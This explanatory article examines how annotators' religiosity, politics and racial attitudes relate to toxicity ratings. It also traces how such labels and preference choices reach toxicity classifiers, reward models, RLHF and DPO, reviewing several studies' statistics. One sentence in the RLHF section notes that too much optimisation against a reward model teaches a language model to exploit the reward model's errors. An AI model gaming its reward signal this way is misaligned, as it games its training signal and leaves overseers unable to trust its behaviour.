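# How annotators' beliefs and religiosity shape toxicity labels and reward models

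## What is a toxicity label, and how does it reach a reward model?

A toxicity label is a judgement that a piece of text is rude, hateful, threatening or otherwise harmful. Annotators, who are usually paid, often label comments from social media. Developers use the labels to train software that recognises toxic text. Annotators also compare two chatbot answers and pick the better one. Developers use those choices to train reward models, which they then use to shape the behaviour of language models.

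Annotators often disagree about toxicity. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness or vague instructions, but some correlates with annotators' politics, their attitudes to race, their familiarity with a dialect and how much religion matters to them. A model trained on labels learns whatever standard the labels reflect, so researchers have asked whether the make-up of the annotator pool affects the model's behaviour.

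### From five ratings to one label

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Each person rated 20 comments, and each comment was rated by five people. In one comment, a Twitter user called the target "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic" and said that somebody else had at least served. Two annotators rated it very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic and one not at all toxic.

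Most classifiers learn from a single label per comment, so someone has to combine the five ratings into one. Kumar and colleagues took the median, which is the middle rating when the five are sorted, and counted a comment as toxic if its median was "moderately toxic" or higher. With five annotators, this gives the same result as a majority vote on whether the comment is at least "moderately toxic". Other rules are equally defensible, and they do not all give this comment the same label. In the table, the scale runs from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely").

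| Rule | Result for the "weirdo" comment |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, "slightly toxic" or above counts as yes | Toxic (4 of 5) |
| Majority vote, "moderately toxic" or above counts as yes | Toxic (3 of 5) |
| Majority vote, "very toxic" or above counts as yes | Not toxic (2 of 5) |
| Average rating, toxic from 2 upwards | Not toxic (average 1.8) |
| Soft label, the share who said "moderately toxic" or above | 0.6 |

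Under the second rule, one person decides the outcome. If the annotator who chose "moderately" had chosen "slightly", the comment would have entered the dataset as harmless. Replacing one annotator with a stricter or more lenient one can therefore change the label when the vote is close, but not when everyone agrees. The majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was, which matters again during training.

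Only 15% of the comments in this dataset received five identical ratings. That share would be higher in ordinary social media traffic, because Kumar and colleagues deliberately included more of the comments that people in a pilot study had disagreed on. In another pilot, they collected ten ratings per comment and found that five were enough to come within 10% of the final result for 78% of comments.

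### Measuring agreement

Researchers often sum up the agreement in a whole dataset as one number. A common choice is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares two quantities. The observed disagreement is how often two annotators of the same comment differ. The expected disagreement is how often two ratings would differ if someone drew them at random from the entire dataset, ignoring which comments they belonged to. The formula is:

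alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. On a graded scale, the calculation can also weight disagreements by their size, so that a disagreement between "very" and "extremely" lowers alpha less than one between "not at all" and "extremely".

Alpha's correction for chance makes a large difference when toxic comments are rare. Suppose two annotators agree 90% of the time on whether a comment is toxic. If half of all answers are "toxic", two answers drawn at random differ 50% of the time, and alpha is 0.8. If only one answer in ten is "toxic", two answers drawn at random differ 18% of the time, and the same 90% agreement gives an alpha of 0.44.

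A low alpha can result from inattentive annotators or from careful annotators with different standards. Annotators can also agree that a comment is toxic but disagree about why. Kumar and colleagues asked annotators why a comment was toxic (as an insult, a threat, profanity and so on) and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic on which 1 and 0 mean the same as they do for alpha. The typical group of five scored 0.10.

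### Measuring the effect of a trait

Researchers test whether a trait is associated with stricter rating by comparing groups of annotators, and usually report the result as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in a reference group, and a value of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups.

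Kumar and colleagues found that annotators who identified as LGBTQ+ had higher odds of calling a comment toxic than those who did not, with an odds ratio of 1.644. If an annotator outside the group would call 20% of comments toxic, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 1.644 gives odds of 0.41, so an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ annotator would call about 29% toxic. Reading the ratio as "64% more likely" would wrongly give 33%, and the error grows as the starting percentage rises. Annotators who had already seen toxic comments online had an odds ratio of 0.78, and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely to call a comment toxic.

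"Otherwise similar" refers to a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. The model can only hold constant what the survey asked about, so an odds ratio from a survey like this one is an association that some unmeasured habit or experience may explain.

An annotator's identity, beliefs and religiosity are different traits. Identity is membership in a group, such as a race, gender or denomination. Beliefs are what the person holds to be true or right, for instance that offensive speech should stay legal. Religiosity is how important religion is to the person, whichever religion it is. Two Catholics may differ widely in religiosity, and a Baptist may be as religious as a Muslim. Kumar and colleagues measured religiosity in their survey with a single question, "How important is religion in your life?" About a third of the participants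 chose "not important" and nearly as many chose "very important". The survey did not record which religion participants belonged to, so its results cannot be used to compare faiths.

### Toxicity classifiers

Judgements like these reach language models by two routes, one of which is through toxicity classifiers. The best known is Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Since 2017, programs have been able to send it a short text and get back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness, lack of respect or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation.

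Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. In 29, developers used it to score text and remove what it rated as toxic before training a language model on the rest. In 61, researchers used it to evaluate language models, mostly by scoring their output. Its scores therefore affect what models have the chance to learn and which models look safe.

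Both uses need a cut-off, and Hartmann and colleagues object that researchers often picked one ad hoc, such as 0.7, and did not report it in their papers. The score is also hard to interpret, because 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object to the text. When Kumar and colleagues compared the scores with their own annotators' ratings, the median annotator considered toxic only about half of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or above.

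Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were. Outsiders can show that Perspective scores German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, but they cannot tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of training texts caused the difference. They also cannot check whether annotators' beliefs affected the scores, which is a serious gap because Perspective is the most widely used tool in the field.

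According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and users will get no direct help switching to a replacement. Its standard will probably outlast it, because Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as the most used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw had released for public competitions. Some newer filters, such as Llama Guard, take their definition of harm from a written policy, which moves part of the judgement from a pool of annotators to whoever writes the policy.

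### Preference pairs and reward models

The other route needs no toxicity labels. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and chooses one of the responses. When the aim is safety, the instructions ask for the less harmful one. The prompt, the two responses and the choice form a preference pair. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer the chosen response on a five- or eight-point scale. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly discard this rating and keep only the choice.

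A reward model is a model trained on such pairs to give any response to a prompt a single score. Developers usually make one from a language model, replacing its text output with a number. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. For two responses A and B with scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

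Under this formula, the probability that an annotator prefers A depends on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The lead is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator prefers A, so a change in the lead can be expressed as an odds ratio, like those above. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible under the formula.

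Only the difference between the scores counts, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Similarly, an annotator who finds every response somewhat more toxic than other people do, but ranks the responses in the same order, will choose the same winners. Strictness affects the data only when it changes a choice. For example, it might lead an annotator to prefer a bland refusal to a useful answer that contains a swear word. So a group's higher toxicity ratings do not by themselves show that a reward model trained on that group's choices would differ.

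In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then train a reward model on preference pairs. The language model then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and too much optimisation against it teaches the language model to exploit its errors.

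Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It compares the language model in training with a frozen copy from before training, and uses the change in a response's probability as the score:

r(response) = β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the frozen copy)

The number β sets how strongly the method keeps the new model close to the old one. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model so that the chosen responses score higher than the rejected ones. DPO has no separate reward model, but it uses the same preference pairs as RLHF, so the annotators' judgments still affect the trained model.

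If a reward model regularly ranks one group's favoured answers highest, training will push the language model towards those answers. In the solution Lambert derives for RLHF, the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order. Yang (2025) therefore seems to go too far in *Reward Model Perspectives* by arguing that any two reward models that rank responses in the same order will produce the same language model.

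Humans no longer make all of these choices. Lambert reports that in most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods, a strong language model picks the preferred response. A human annotator's religiosity could affect such a dataset only indirectly, through what the judging model learned in training.

### The links in the chain

The claim that annotators' religiosity shapes reward models is really several claims, and each needs its own evidence:

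- More religious annotators rate the same texts differently from less religious ones, after allowing for age, politics and other traits, and the difference is large enough to notice beside ordinary disagreement.
- The difference survives the cut-off and the vote, which requires enough close calls and an annotator pool that leans one way.
- Annotators who differ in their toxicity ratings also differ in which of two responses they choose.
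- A model trained on one group's judgements behaves differently from a model trained on another's.

Researchers have measured how annotators' traits correlate with their ratings, and have compared language models tuned on ratings from different groups. How an annotator's religiosity affects a reward model's scores is still mostly inferred from those results. According to Lambert, the field's open questions include who the annotators are and whether professionals who are given instructions apply those instructions or their own values.

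## Do religious annotators call more comments toxic?

In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, annotators who said religion was very important in their lives had 1.84 times the odds of rating a comment toxic, compared with otherwise similar annotators who said it was not important. No other demographic trait in the survey made as large a difference.

### The main result

Kumar and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them $1 for a survey that took a median of 13 minutes. The 17,280 participants rated 107,620 comments in batches of 20, with five ratings per comment. That makes nearly 27,000 batches, so some participants presumably took the survey more than once. The survey picked each person's comments at random, so religious and non-religious participants should have seen much the same mix.

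In the regression, a rating of "moderately toxic" or above counts as toxic. Besides religiosity, the regression includes age, gender, race, politics, education, experience of online abuse and opinions about technology. The last column of the table is calculated by assuming that someone in the reference group would flag 30% of comments.

| Annotator | Reference group | Odds ratio | Chance of flagging a comment |
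|---|---|---|---|
| Religion not too important | Not important | 1.216 | 34.3% |
| Religion somewhat important | Not important | 1.572 | 40.3% |
| Religion very important | Not important | 1.840 | 44.1% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.644 | 41.3% |
| Has been a target of toxic comments | Has not | 1.483 | 38.9% |
| Advanced degree | High school | 1.365 | 36.9% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.330 | 36.3% |
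| Conservative | Liberal | 1.024 (not significant) | 30.5% |

At that starting rate, a very religious annotator flags about 45% of comments and a non-religious one flags 30%. The gap in percentage points depends on the starting rate. If the non-religious annotator flags only 10%, the same odds ratio means the very religious one flags 17%. The gap is probably smaller on everyday social media comments, because the dataset has unusually many contentious ones.

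The odds that an annotator calls a comment toxic rise with each step in religiosity. Even annotators who called religion "not too important" flagged more comments as toxic than those who called it "not important". The largest increase is from "not too important" to "somewhat important", which multiplies the odds by about 1.29.

The regression gives little evidence that the religion effect is really a political one, even though religious Americans are more often conservative. The effect of religion remains when politics is held constant, and conservatives and liberals hardly differ when religion is held constant. However, the regression averages over all comments, so political differences that go in opposite directions on different kinds of comments could cancel out.

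### How solid is the estimate?

The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1.77 to 1.91 for the "very important" group. That may be too narrow because, as *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) points out, the regression has no separate baseline (random intercept) for each annotator or comment. Twenty ratings from one habitually strict person carry less information than one rating each from 20 people, and a model that ignores this understates the uncertainty. The regression by Kumar and colleagues does allow for some extra variation. Even if the true standard error were three times as large, the interval would run from about 1.64 to 2.07, so this problem alone is unlikely to overturn the result.

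Maurer and colleagues' results from two other datasets are more of a challenge. After they gave each annotator and each comment a baseline, no annotator trait had a clear effect on its own in either dataset. Most of the clear effects came from the wording of the comments, such as the number of hateful words. One of the datasets records annotators' religious affiliation, but not how important religion is to them. However, the two datasets had only 262 and 1,385 annotators after cleaning, and the method is designed to shrink small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it could miss a moderate effect in samples of that size.

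Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, reanalysed Kumar and colleagues' data by measuring polarisation, which is high when the ratings of a comment form separate peaks instead of clustering around one value. They found that groups further apart, such as irreligious and very religious annotators, were more divided. This fits the rising odds ratios but is not a replication, because it comes from the same participants. They also found that, with only five ratings per comment, many comments had polarisation that no grouping of the annotators could fully account for.

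### Which kinds of toxicity?

Participants who rated a comment at least "slightly toxic" also ticked their reasons. Kumar and colleagues ran a separate regression for each reason, using only comments that participants had called toxic. The table gives the odds ratios for ticking each reason, with the LGBTQ+ results for comparison.

| Reason | Religion very important | LGBTQ+ |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 1.878 | 1.865 |
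| Sexual harassment | 1.674 | 1.625 |
| Profanity | 1.604 | 1.323 |
| Insult | 1.452 | 1.387 |
| Attack on identity | 1.305 | 1.270 |

Religious annotators ticked every reason more often. Kumar and colleagues name threats and profanity as the largest increases in their main text, but their appendix shows a larger increase for sexual harassment than for profanity.

Religious annotators' odds of flagging a comment rise more for threats than for profanity, and least for attacks on identity, the category that would include insults to a religion. This doesn't fit well with the idea that they object mainly to swearing or to attacks on their faith, though profanity may play some part, since it is where they differ most from LGBTQ+ annotators. The survey did not separate attacks on religion from attacks on race, gender or sexuality, so the average for identity attacks could still hide a strong reaction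 to anti-religious comments.

### What tuning a filter says about groups

An odds ratio describes an average difference between groups, but it does not show how well a person's group predicts what that person wants. Kumar and colleagues tested this by adjusting the cut-off on Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, and comparing the result with participants' answers about which comments they wanted to see.

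The best single cut-off for everyone, chosen by F1 score, had an accuracy of 37%. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged comments that people did not want to see) with recall (the share of unwanted comments that the filter flagged). Giving each participant a personal cut-off raised average accuracy to 68%, a reported improvement of 86%. About 72% of participants did better with a personal cut-off than with the shared one.

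The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the shared filter had a precision of only 35%. About two in three of the comments it flagged were ones people did not object to, so flagging nothing would have been more accurate. Kumar and colleagues also do not mention setting aside any comments for testing. If they chose and tested each personal cut-off on the same 20 ratings, some of the gain comes from overfitting, and the gain would be smaller on new comments.

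Group cut-offs helped much less. The paper's introduction reports a 22% improvement for cut-offs by demographic group, but the highest figure in the detailed results is 20.6%, for cut-offs by age. Cut-offs by religiosity came second, raising accuracy from 37% to 41%, a relative gain of 10.8%, ahead of gender (7.5%) and parenthood (5.4%). Cut-offs by politics or LGBTQ+ identity did not improve accuracy, and cut-offs by race slightly reduced it.

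So religiosity partly predicts what a person wants filtered, but other factors account for most of the differences between people. The LGBTQ+ result shows that a trait can have an odds ratio as high as 1.644 without improving the filter. One reason may be that LGBTQ+ participants made up only 16% of the sample. Another may be that people don't always want to filter out comments they consider toxic. Of the comments participants rated at least "slightly toxic", they did not want to see 37%.

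Adjusting the cut-off also cannot change the order in which Perspective ranks comments. Of 100 comments that Perspective scored far above the participants' ratings, 82 contained profanity that participants did not find toxic. A group that objects strongly to threats but tolerates swearing therefore cannot get the filter it wants by adjusting the cut-off alone.

Which annotator traits matter most depends on the method. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that age was an especially strong signal for predicting ratings in the same dataset. But in the regression by Kumar and colleagues, the largest odds ratio for age is only 1.238.

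### Do higher ratings follow severity?

Religious annotators could rate more comments as toxic and still agree with everyone else about which comments are worse. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tested this on Kumar and colleagues' data in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. They grouped annotators by the combination of religiosity, sexuality and age. Nobody can observe a comment's "true" severity, so they compared each group's scores with those of annotators outside the group. They converted the outsiders' scores to yes-or-no labels at four cut-offs and averaged the results.

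Their first measure, monotonic precision area, captures whether each step up a group's scale makes it more likely that outsiders also find the comment toxic. Let p(s) be the share of comments that outsiders call toxic among those to which the group gave exactly the score s. For each score from 1 to 4, the calculation compares p(s) with the highest share reached so far at each lower score, and adds up the differences:

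Y(s) = Σ [p(s) − max(p(0), …, p(i))], for i from 0 to s − 1

The final measure is the sum of Y(1) to Y(4), divided by the largest value that sum can take, which is 6 on a five-point scale. If outsiders call toxic 10% of the comments a group scored 0, 20% of those it scored 1, 40% of those it scored 2, 60% of those it scored 3 and 80% of those it scored 4, the measure is 0.60. If the percentages are instead 20%, 40%, 40%, 40% and 50%, the measure falls to 0.20, because outsiders are no more likely to call a comment toxic if the group scored it 3 than if the group scored it 1.

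The second measure, weighted recall area, is the probability that the group gives a strictly higher score to a comment that outsiders call toxic than to one that outsiders do not call toxic.

Groups for whom religion is important consistently did worse on monotonic precision area, and therefore on the average of the two measures. When a religious annotator rates a comment "very toxic" rather than "slightly toxic", it is a weaker sign that other people also find the comment worse.

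The measure compares each group's ratings with everybody else's, so a group with a coherent but unusual view of severity will score low. A low score is therefore not evidence of poor judgement. LGBTQ+ groups also scored low on this measure. Mishra and colleagues also studied ratings of AI-generated images. Groups of Black annotators had the lowest scores on both measures when they were compared with the rest of the crowd, but not when they were compared with trained raters who followed written guidelines. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may have covered harms that the crowd overlooked, and they warn against using the measures to exclude groups.

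### A lower threshold

Religious annotators may see the same differences between comments as everyone else but have a lower threshold for calling one toxic. The rise across all five reasons seems at first to support this, since it suggests that they are stricter in general rather than especially concerned with one topic.

But those regressions cover only comments that participants had already called toxic. If religious annotators were just flagging milder comments, they should have reported fewer insults and threats in the comments they flagged, but they reported more. They may also have a lower threshold for citing each reason, which would fit the data but comes close to restating the finding.

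The severity results are also evidence against the idea that religious groups differ only in their threshold for toxicity. When Mishra and colleagues simulated annotators who systematically lowered some of their scores, monotonic precision area changed little, while weighted recall area fell considerably. The religious groups' deficit is in monotonic precision area, which is not what a simple shift would produce. However, the simulation did not include an upward shift, and a very strict group might give comments of unequal severity similar scores near the top of the scale.

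### Different moral concerns

Religious annotators might instead have different ideas of what makes a comment wrong. The best evidence on moral values comes from Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, who asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of English-language comments on a scale from 0 to 4. Each person rated 40 comments and then answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about right and wrong. One of them is "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard." The answers give each person a score from 1 to 5 on six values:

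- Care: avoiding physical and emotional harm to others.
- Equality: equal treatment and equal outcomes.
- Proportionality: rewards that match merit or contribution.
- Loyalty: cooperating with one's own group and competing with others.
- Authority: deference to legitimate authorities and defence of tradition.
- Purity: avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination.

Average ratings were highest among participants from Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and in a group made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (both 0.80). Davani and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis to test whether regions differ in their ratings partly because they differ in their moral values. Care and Purity both mediated the regional differences, and the estimated effect for Care was about five times as large as that for Purity.

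Individual values were more clearly linked to offensiveness ratings than national averages were. A person who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for Purity. In a 2023 preprint of the study, Davani and colleagues add that most people score high on Care everywhere, while Purity varies more between regions.

Religious people's greater concern for Purity, which includes avoiding spiritual contamination, could explain why they rate comments more strictly. Other research has linked traditionalism, a related value, to stricter ratings of vulgar language. But Davani and colleagues did not measure religiosity, so their study cannot confirm this explanation.

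The effects also look too small to explain the whole gap. For an annotator to go from flagging 30% of comments to flagging 44%, their ratings would have to rise by roughly half a point on the 0-to-4 scale, if ratings follow a bell curve with about the spread that Davani and colleagues observed. If very religious annotators scored a full point higher on both Care and Purity, the two effects together would add at most about 0.19 points. This rough comparison spans different questions and populations, but it suggests that these two values account for less than half of the gap.

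People with similar moral profiles do not reliably give similar ratings either. In *D3CODE* (2024), the paper that introduces the dataset, Davani and colleagues sorted the participants into six clusters by their questionnaire answers. They divided the agreement within each cluster by its members' agreement with outsiders, so a score above 1 means the cluster has a shared perspective. The cluster that agreed most with all six values scored 1.05, which was not significantly different from chance. The cluster that agreed least with them scored 0.75, so its members agreed with outsiders more than with one another. Only one cluster was clearly distinctive, at 1.46.

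### Careless answers

Paid online surveys attract some people who click through without reading. If these people also tend to claim that religion is very important to them, their answers could create a link between religiosity and toxicity labels that has nothing to do with faith.

As a precaution, Kumar and colleagues accepted only workers with an approval rating of at least 95% on earlier tasks. At the end of the survey, participants had to choose from four options the word it had used for the comments ("toxic"), so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. They also had to define toxic content in their own words, and their answers had to meet a minimum standard.

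These checks would catch many inattentive people, but not someone who reads the questions and then calls nearly everything toxic. Davani and colleagues were better able to catch such people because they mixed five plainly inoffensive comments into each batch and removed participants who failed that check.

Purely random clicking would not produce the pattern in the data. Random clickers would be spread evenly over the four answers about religion, so they would make up the largest share of the smallest group, "not too important", which had 12% of participants. But that group had the smallest increase in odds. Always clicking the first option would not produce the pattern either. The first options were "extremely toxic" and "not important", so clicking them would make non-religious annotators look stricter.

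A habit of choosing strong or agreeable answers could produce the effect. Someone with this habit might say that religion is very important, that technology is very positive and that a comment is very toxic. In the regression, people who rated the impact of technology "very positive" had 1.142 times the odds of flagging a comment compared with those who were neutral, which is slight evidence of this habit. The habit might also explain why religious annotators ticked more reasons of every kind, and why their high scores follow severity less closely. In another simulation by Mishra and colleagues, annotators gave random scores above 0 to severe items and 0 to everything else. Their monotonic precision area fell sharply, while their weighted recall area hardly changed.

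Careless answers could explain the whole effect, however, only if there were a lot of them. Suppose that careful annotators flag 30% of comments whatever their religiosity, and that all the careless ones say religion is very important. If careless annotators flag 90% of comments, they would have to make up nearly a quarter of the "very important" group to raise its rate to 44%. If they pick toxicity ratings at random, and so flag 60%, they would have to be almost half of the group. Shares that large seem unlikely after the checks, but a smaller number of careless annotators could still inflate the odds ratio.

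The public dataset would allow a direct test because it contains many comments that almost nobody considers toxic. If very religious annotators flag even those much more often than other people do, careless or indiscriminate answering becomes a more plausible explanation. A gap mainly on contentious comments would instead suggest a real difference in standards.

### Beyond one American platform

All of the direct evidence on religiosity comes from US residents on one platform, Mechanical Turk. Its workers are not a random sample of Americans, and religious people who do paid online tasks may differ from other religious Americans. Participants also saw each comment without the conversation around it, so they may have had to guess whether the writer was joking.

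The survey had no question about which religion participants belonged to, so the average effect could come from one large religious group, while smaller groups show no effect or the opposite effect. The result probably describes mostly Christians, since they are the largest religious group in the United States.

Datasets that record religious affiliation could help, but they often include too few people from minority faiths. The dataset used in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) has only 56 Muslim annotators, or 0.7% of the total, although it records Muslims as the target of a comment 12,509 times. With so few annotators, it would be hard to separate the effect of being Muslim from the habits of a few individuals.

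No one seems to have replicated the effect outside the United States, but suitable data may already exist. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of datasets that keep individual ratings, lists several that record religion and include annotators from other countries. IndoToxic2024 covers hate speech and toxicity in Indonesian. NLPositionality contains toxicity judgements from participants around the world. PRISM records which chatbot responses participants from 75 countries preferred, so researchers could use it to directly study how religion relates to these preferences.

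## How do political views and attitudes to race change the rating?

Conservative annotators tend to rate anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberal annotators do, and posts with swearing as more offensive. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found both differences in the same group of people. Opposite effects like these may have cancelled out in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, which averaged over all kinds of comments and found that politics made almost no difference.

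### How Sap and colleagues measured attitudes

Sap and colleagues ran two studies with American workers on Mechanical Turk. For each post, participants rated how offensive it seemed to them, how offensive it could seem to anyone, and how racist it was. The two offensiveness ratings were so similar that Sap and colleagues averaged them. They did not define toxicity, because they wanted participants' own opinions.

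In the 15-post study, 641 people rated the same posts. Five posts were anti-Black, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five contained swearing but insulted nobody, such as "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt". The other five, including one that begins "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off", were in African American English (AAE), a variety of English spoken mainly by Black Americans. Sap and colleagues chose posts that each fitted only one category, to keep reactions to the dialect separate from reactions to swearing.

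The 571-post study more closely followed how researchers build a real dataset. Six people rated each post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. The 173 annotators gave 3,171 usable ratings, or about 18 each. The posts came from existing datasets and could combine features, such as AAE with swearing or a slur.

After rating the posts in the 15-post study, participants answered questions about seven attitudes:

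- Racist beliefs: denying that racial inequality exists, or resenting minorities. One item states that minorities "are getting too demanding in their push for equal rights".
- Free offensive speech: believing that people should be free to say offensive things.
- Harm of hate speech: believing that offensive language hurts minorities and encourages discrimination.
- Traditionalism: valuing obedience, self-restraint, customs and respect for elders.
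- Language purism: believing that there is a correct way to use English.
- Empathy: imagining other people's perspectives and sharing their feelings.
- Altruism: treating social justice and equality as guiding principles.

The 571-post study used only one question per attitude, the one that had tracked the ratings best in the 15-post study.

### Anti-Black posts

The table shows how each trait correlated with offensiveness ratings in the 15-post study. A dash means that the correlation was not significant.

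| Trait | Anti-Black posts | AAE posts | Posts with swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.513 | – | – |
| Free offensive speech | −0.394 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.374 | – | 0.171 |
| Traditionalism | −0.206 | – | 0.252 |
| Language purism | −0.154 | – | 0.106 |
| Empathy | 0.285 | – | – |
| Altruism | 0.380 | – | – |
| Harm of hate speech | 0.451 | – | – |

Correlations run from −1 to 1. The correlation of −0.513 means that people one standard deviation above average in racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts about half a standard deviation below average. The annotator's race mattered less. Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white participants rated them 3.59.

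Conservatism and racist beliefs are strongly correlated, at 0.703. Sap and colleagues tested each trait separately, but their published correlations allow a rough calculation of each trait's effect with the other held constant. Among people with equal scores for racist beliefs, the correlation between conservatism and offensiveness ratings shrinks from −0.374 to about −0.02. Among people with the same politics, the correlation between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings is still about −0.38. Racial attitudes therefore seem to account for nearly all of the political difference in ratings of these posts.

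Part of the result for racist beliefs is close to circular. One item on the scale states that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem in the United States, and one of the five posts plays down anti-Black racism in much the same way. Someone who agrees with the item is unlikely to find the post offensive. The correlation can still help predict labels, but it doesn't show that racial attitudes cause the ratings. Participants also answered the attitude questions last, so the posts they had just rated may have influenced their answers.

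With 641 participants, the correlations are fairly precise for these five posts, but five posts cannot represent anti-Black speech in general. The 571-post study included 113 anti-Black posts, and its results were weaker:

| Attitude | Coefficient for offensiveness | Coefficient for racism |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.131 | −0.185 |
| Harm of hate speech | 0.117 (just short of significance) | 0.154 |
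| Free offensive speech | Not significant | −0.138 (just short of significance) |

Politics had no significant effect on either rating of these posts. The numbers in this table are regression coefficients, so comparing −0.131 directly with −0.513 would exaggerate the drop. The design would also produce some weakening, because a single rating is noisier than a person's average over five posts and one question measures an attitude less reliably than a full scale. The sample of 173 people is also too small to detect a small effect. Still, the effect of racist beliefs kept the same direction on a much wider range of posts, while the effect of politics did not clearly do so.

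### African American English and swearing

The evidence on AAE is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. In the 15-post study, no trait correlated significantly with how offensive participants found the AAE posts. Participants with more racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more racist, with a correlation of 0.089. The correlation for conservatism was 0.076, just short of significance.

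The 571-post study found clearer differences. Conservatives rated AAE posts more offensive (a coefficient of 0.143) and more racist (0.206), and traditionalists also rated them more offensive (0.137). To explain the racism ratings, Sap and colleagues suggest that some annotators associate AAE with Black identity and treat any reference to race as racist. The largest coefficient, 0.465, was for conservatives' racism ratings of posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

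However, the AAE posts in the 571-post study could contain swearing and slurs, while those in the 15-post study were chosen to be free of them. Since conservatives also rated plain swearing as more offensive, they may have been reacting partly to the swearing rather than the dialect. To separate the two effects, researchers could show annotators the same message in AAE and in standard English, with and without a swear word.

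Sap and colleagues expected white annotators to rate AAE more harshly than Black annotators would, but found no significant difference in either study. The studies could have missed a small difference, because only about 83 participants in the 15-post study and 35 in the 571-post study were Black.

For posts with swearing, traditional values seem to matter more than politics. The same rough calculation reduces the correlation for conservatism from 0.171 to about 0.05 among people with equal traditionalism scores. The correlation for traditionalism is still about 0.19 among people with the same politics. Conservatism therefore seems to stand in for racial attitudes when the post is racist and for traditional values when it contains swearing.

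### Tweets aimed at women

In a study of misogyny, *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) found that right-leaning annotators were the stricter group. The researchers collected 140 tweets sent to seven authors, journalists and activists. Two of the researchers and an expert in discrimination and media law judged 50 of the tweets to be hate speech. Then 109 American workers each labelled 15 tweets as hate speech or not, and another 15 as either "not hate speech" or one of five kinds of hate speech.

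In the yes-or-no task, right-leaning workers labelled 41.5% of tweets as hate speech and left-leaning workers labelled 28.9%. With six options, the figures rose to 68.1% and 45.4%. Left-leaning workers agreed with the experts more often in both tasks (70.3% against 62.6% in the yes-or-no task, and 68.7% against 53.6% with six options). A worker who labelled nothing as hate speech would have agreed with the experts about 64% of the time, which is more often than right-leaning workers did in either task.

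Workers' moral and sexist attitudes also correlated with how much they flagged:

| Scale | Correlation with share labelled as hate | Correlation with expert agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral integrity (valuing acting on one's principles) | 0.567 | −0.607 |
| Moral self (identifying with moral values) | −0.312 | 0.384 |
| Benevolent sexism (seeing women as needing men's protection) | 0.477 | −0.467 |
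| Hostile sexism (open antagonism towards women) | 0.132 | −0.173 |

The result for benevolent sexism makes some sense, since people who think women need protection may object more to rudeness towards them. But it is odd that two measures of moral commitment point in opposite directions.

Careless answering could explain part of this pattern. Someone clicking at random would label 50% of tweets as hate speech in the yes-or-no task and 83% in the six-option task, because five of the six options are kinds of hate speech. Both political groups flagged more tweets in the six-option task, and the increase was larger among right-leaning workers. People who scored low on conscientiousness also flagged more tweets. Hettiachchi and colleagues excluded nine workers who failed attention checks, but with only 109 left, a few careless people could still affect the results.

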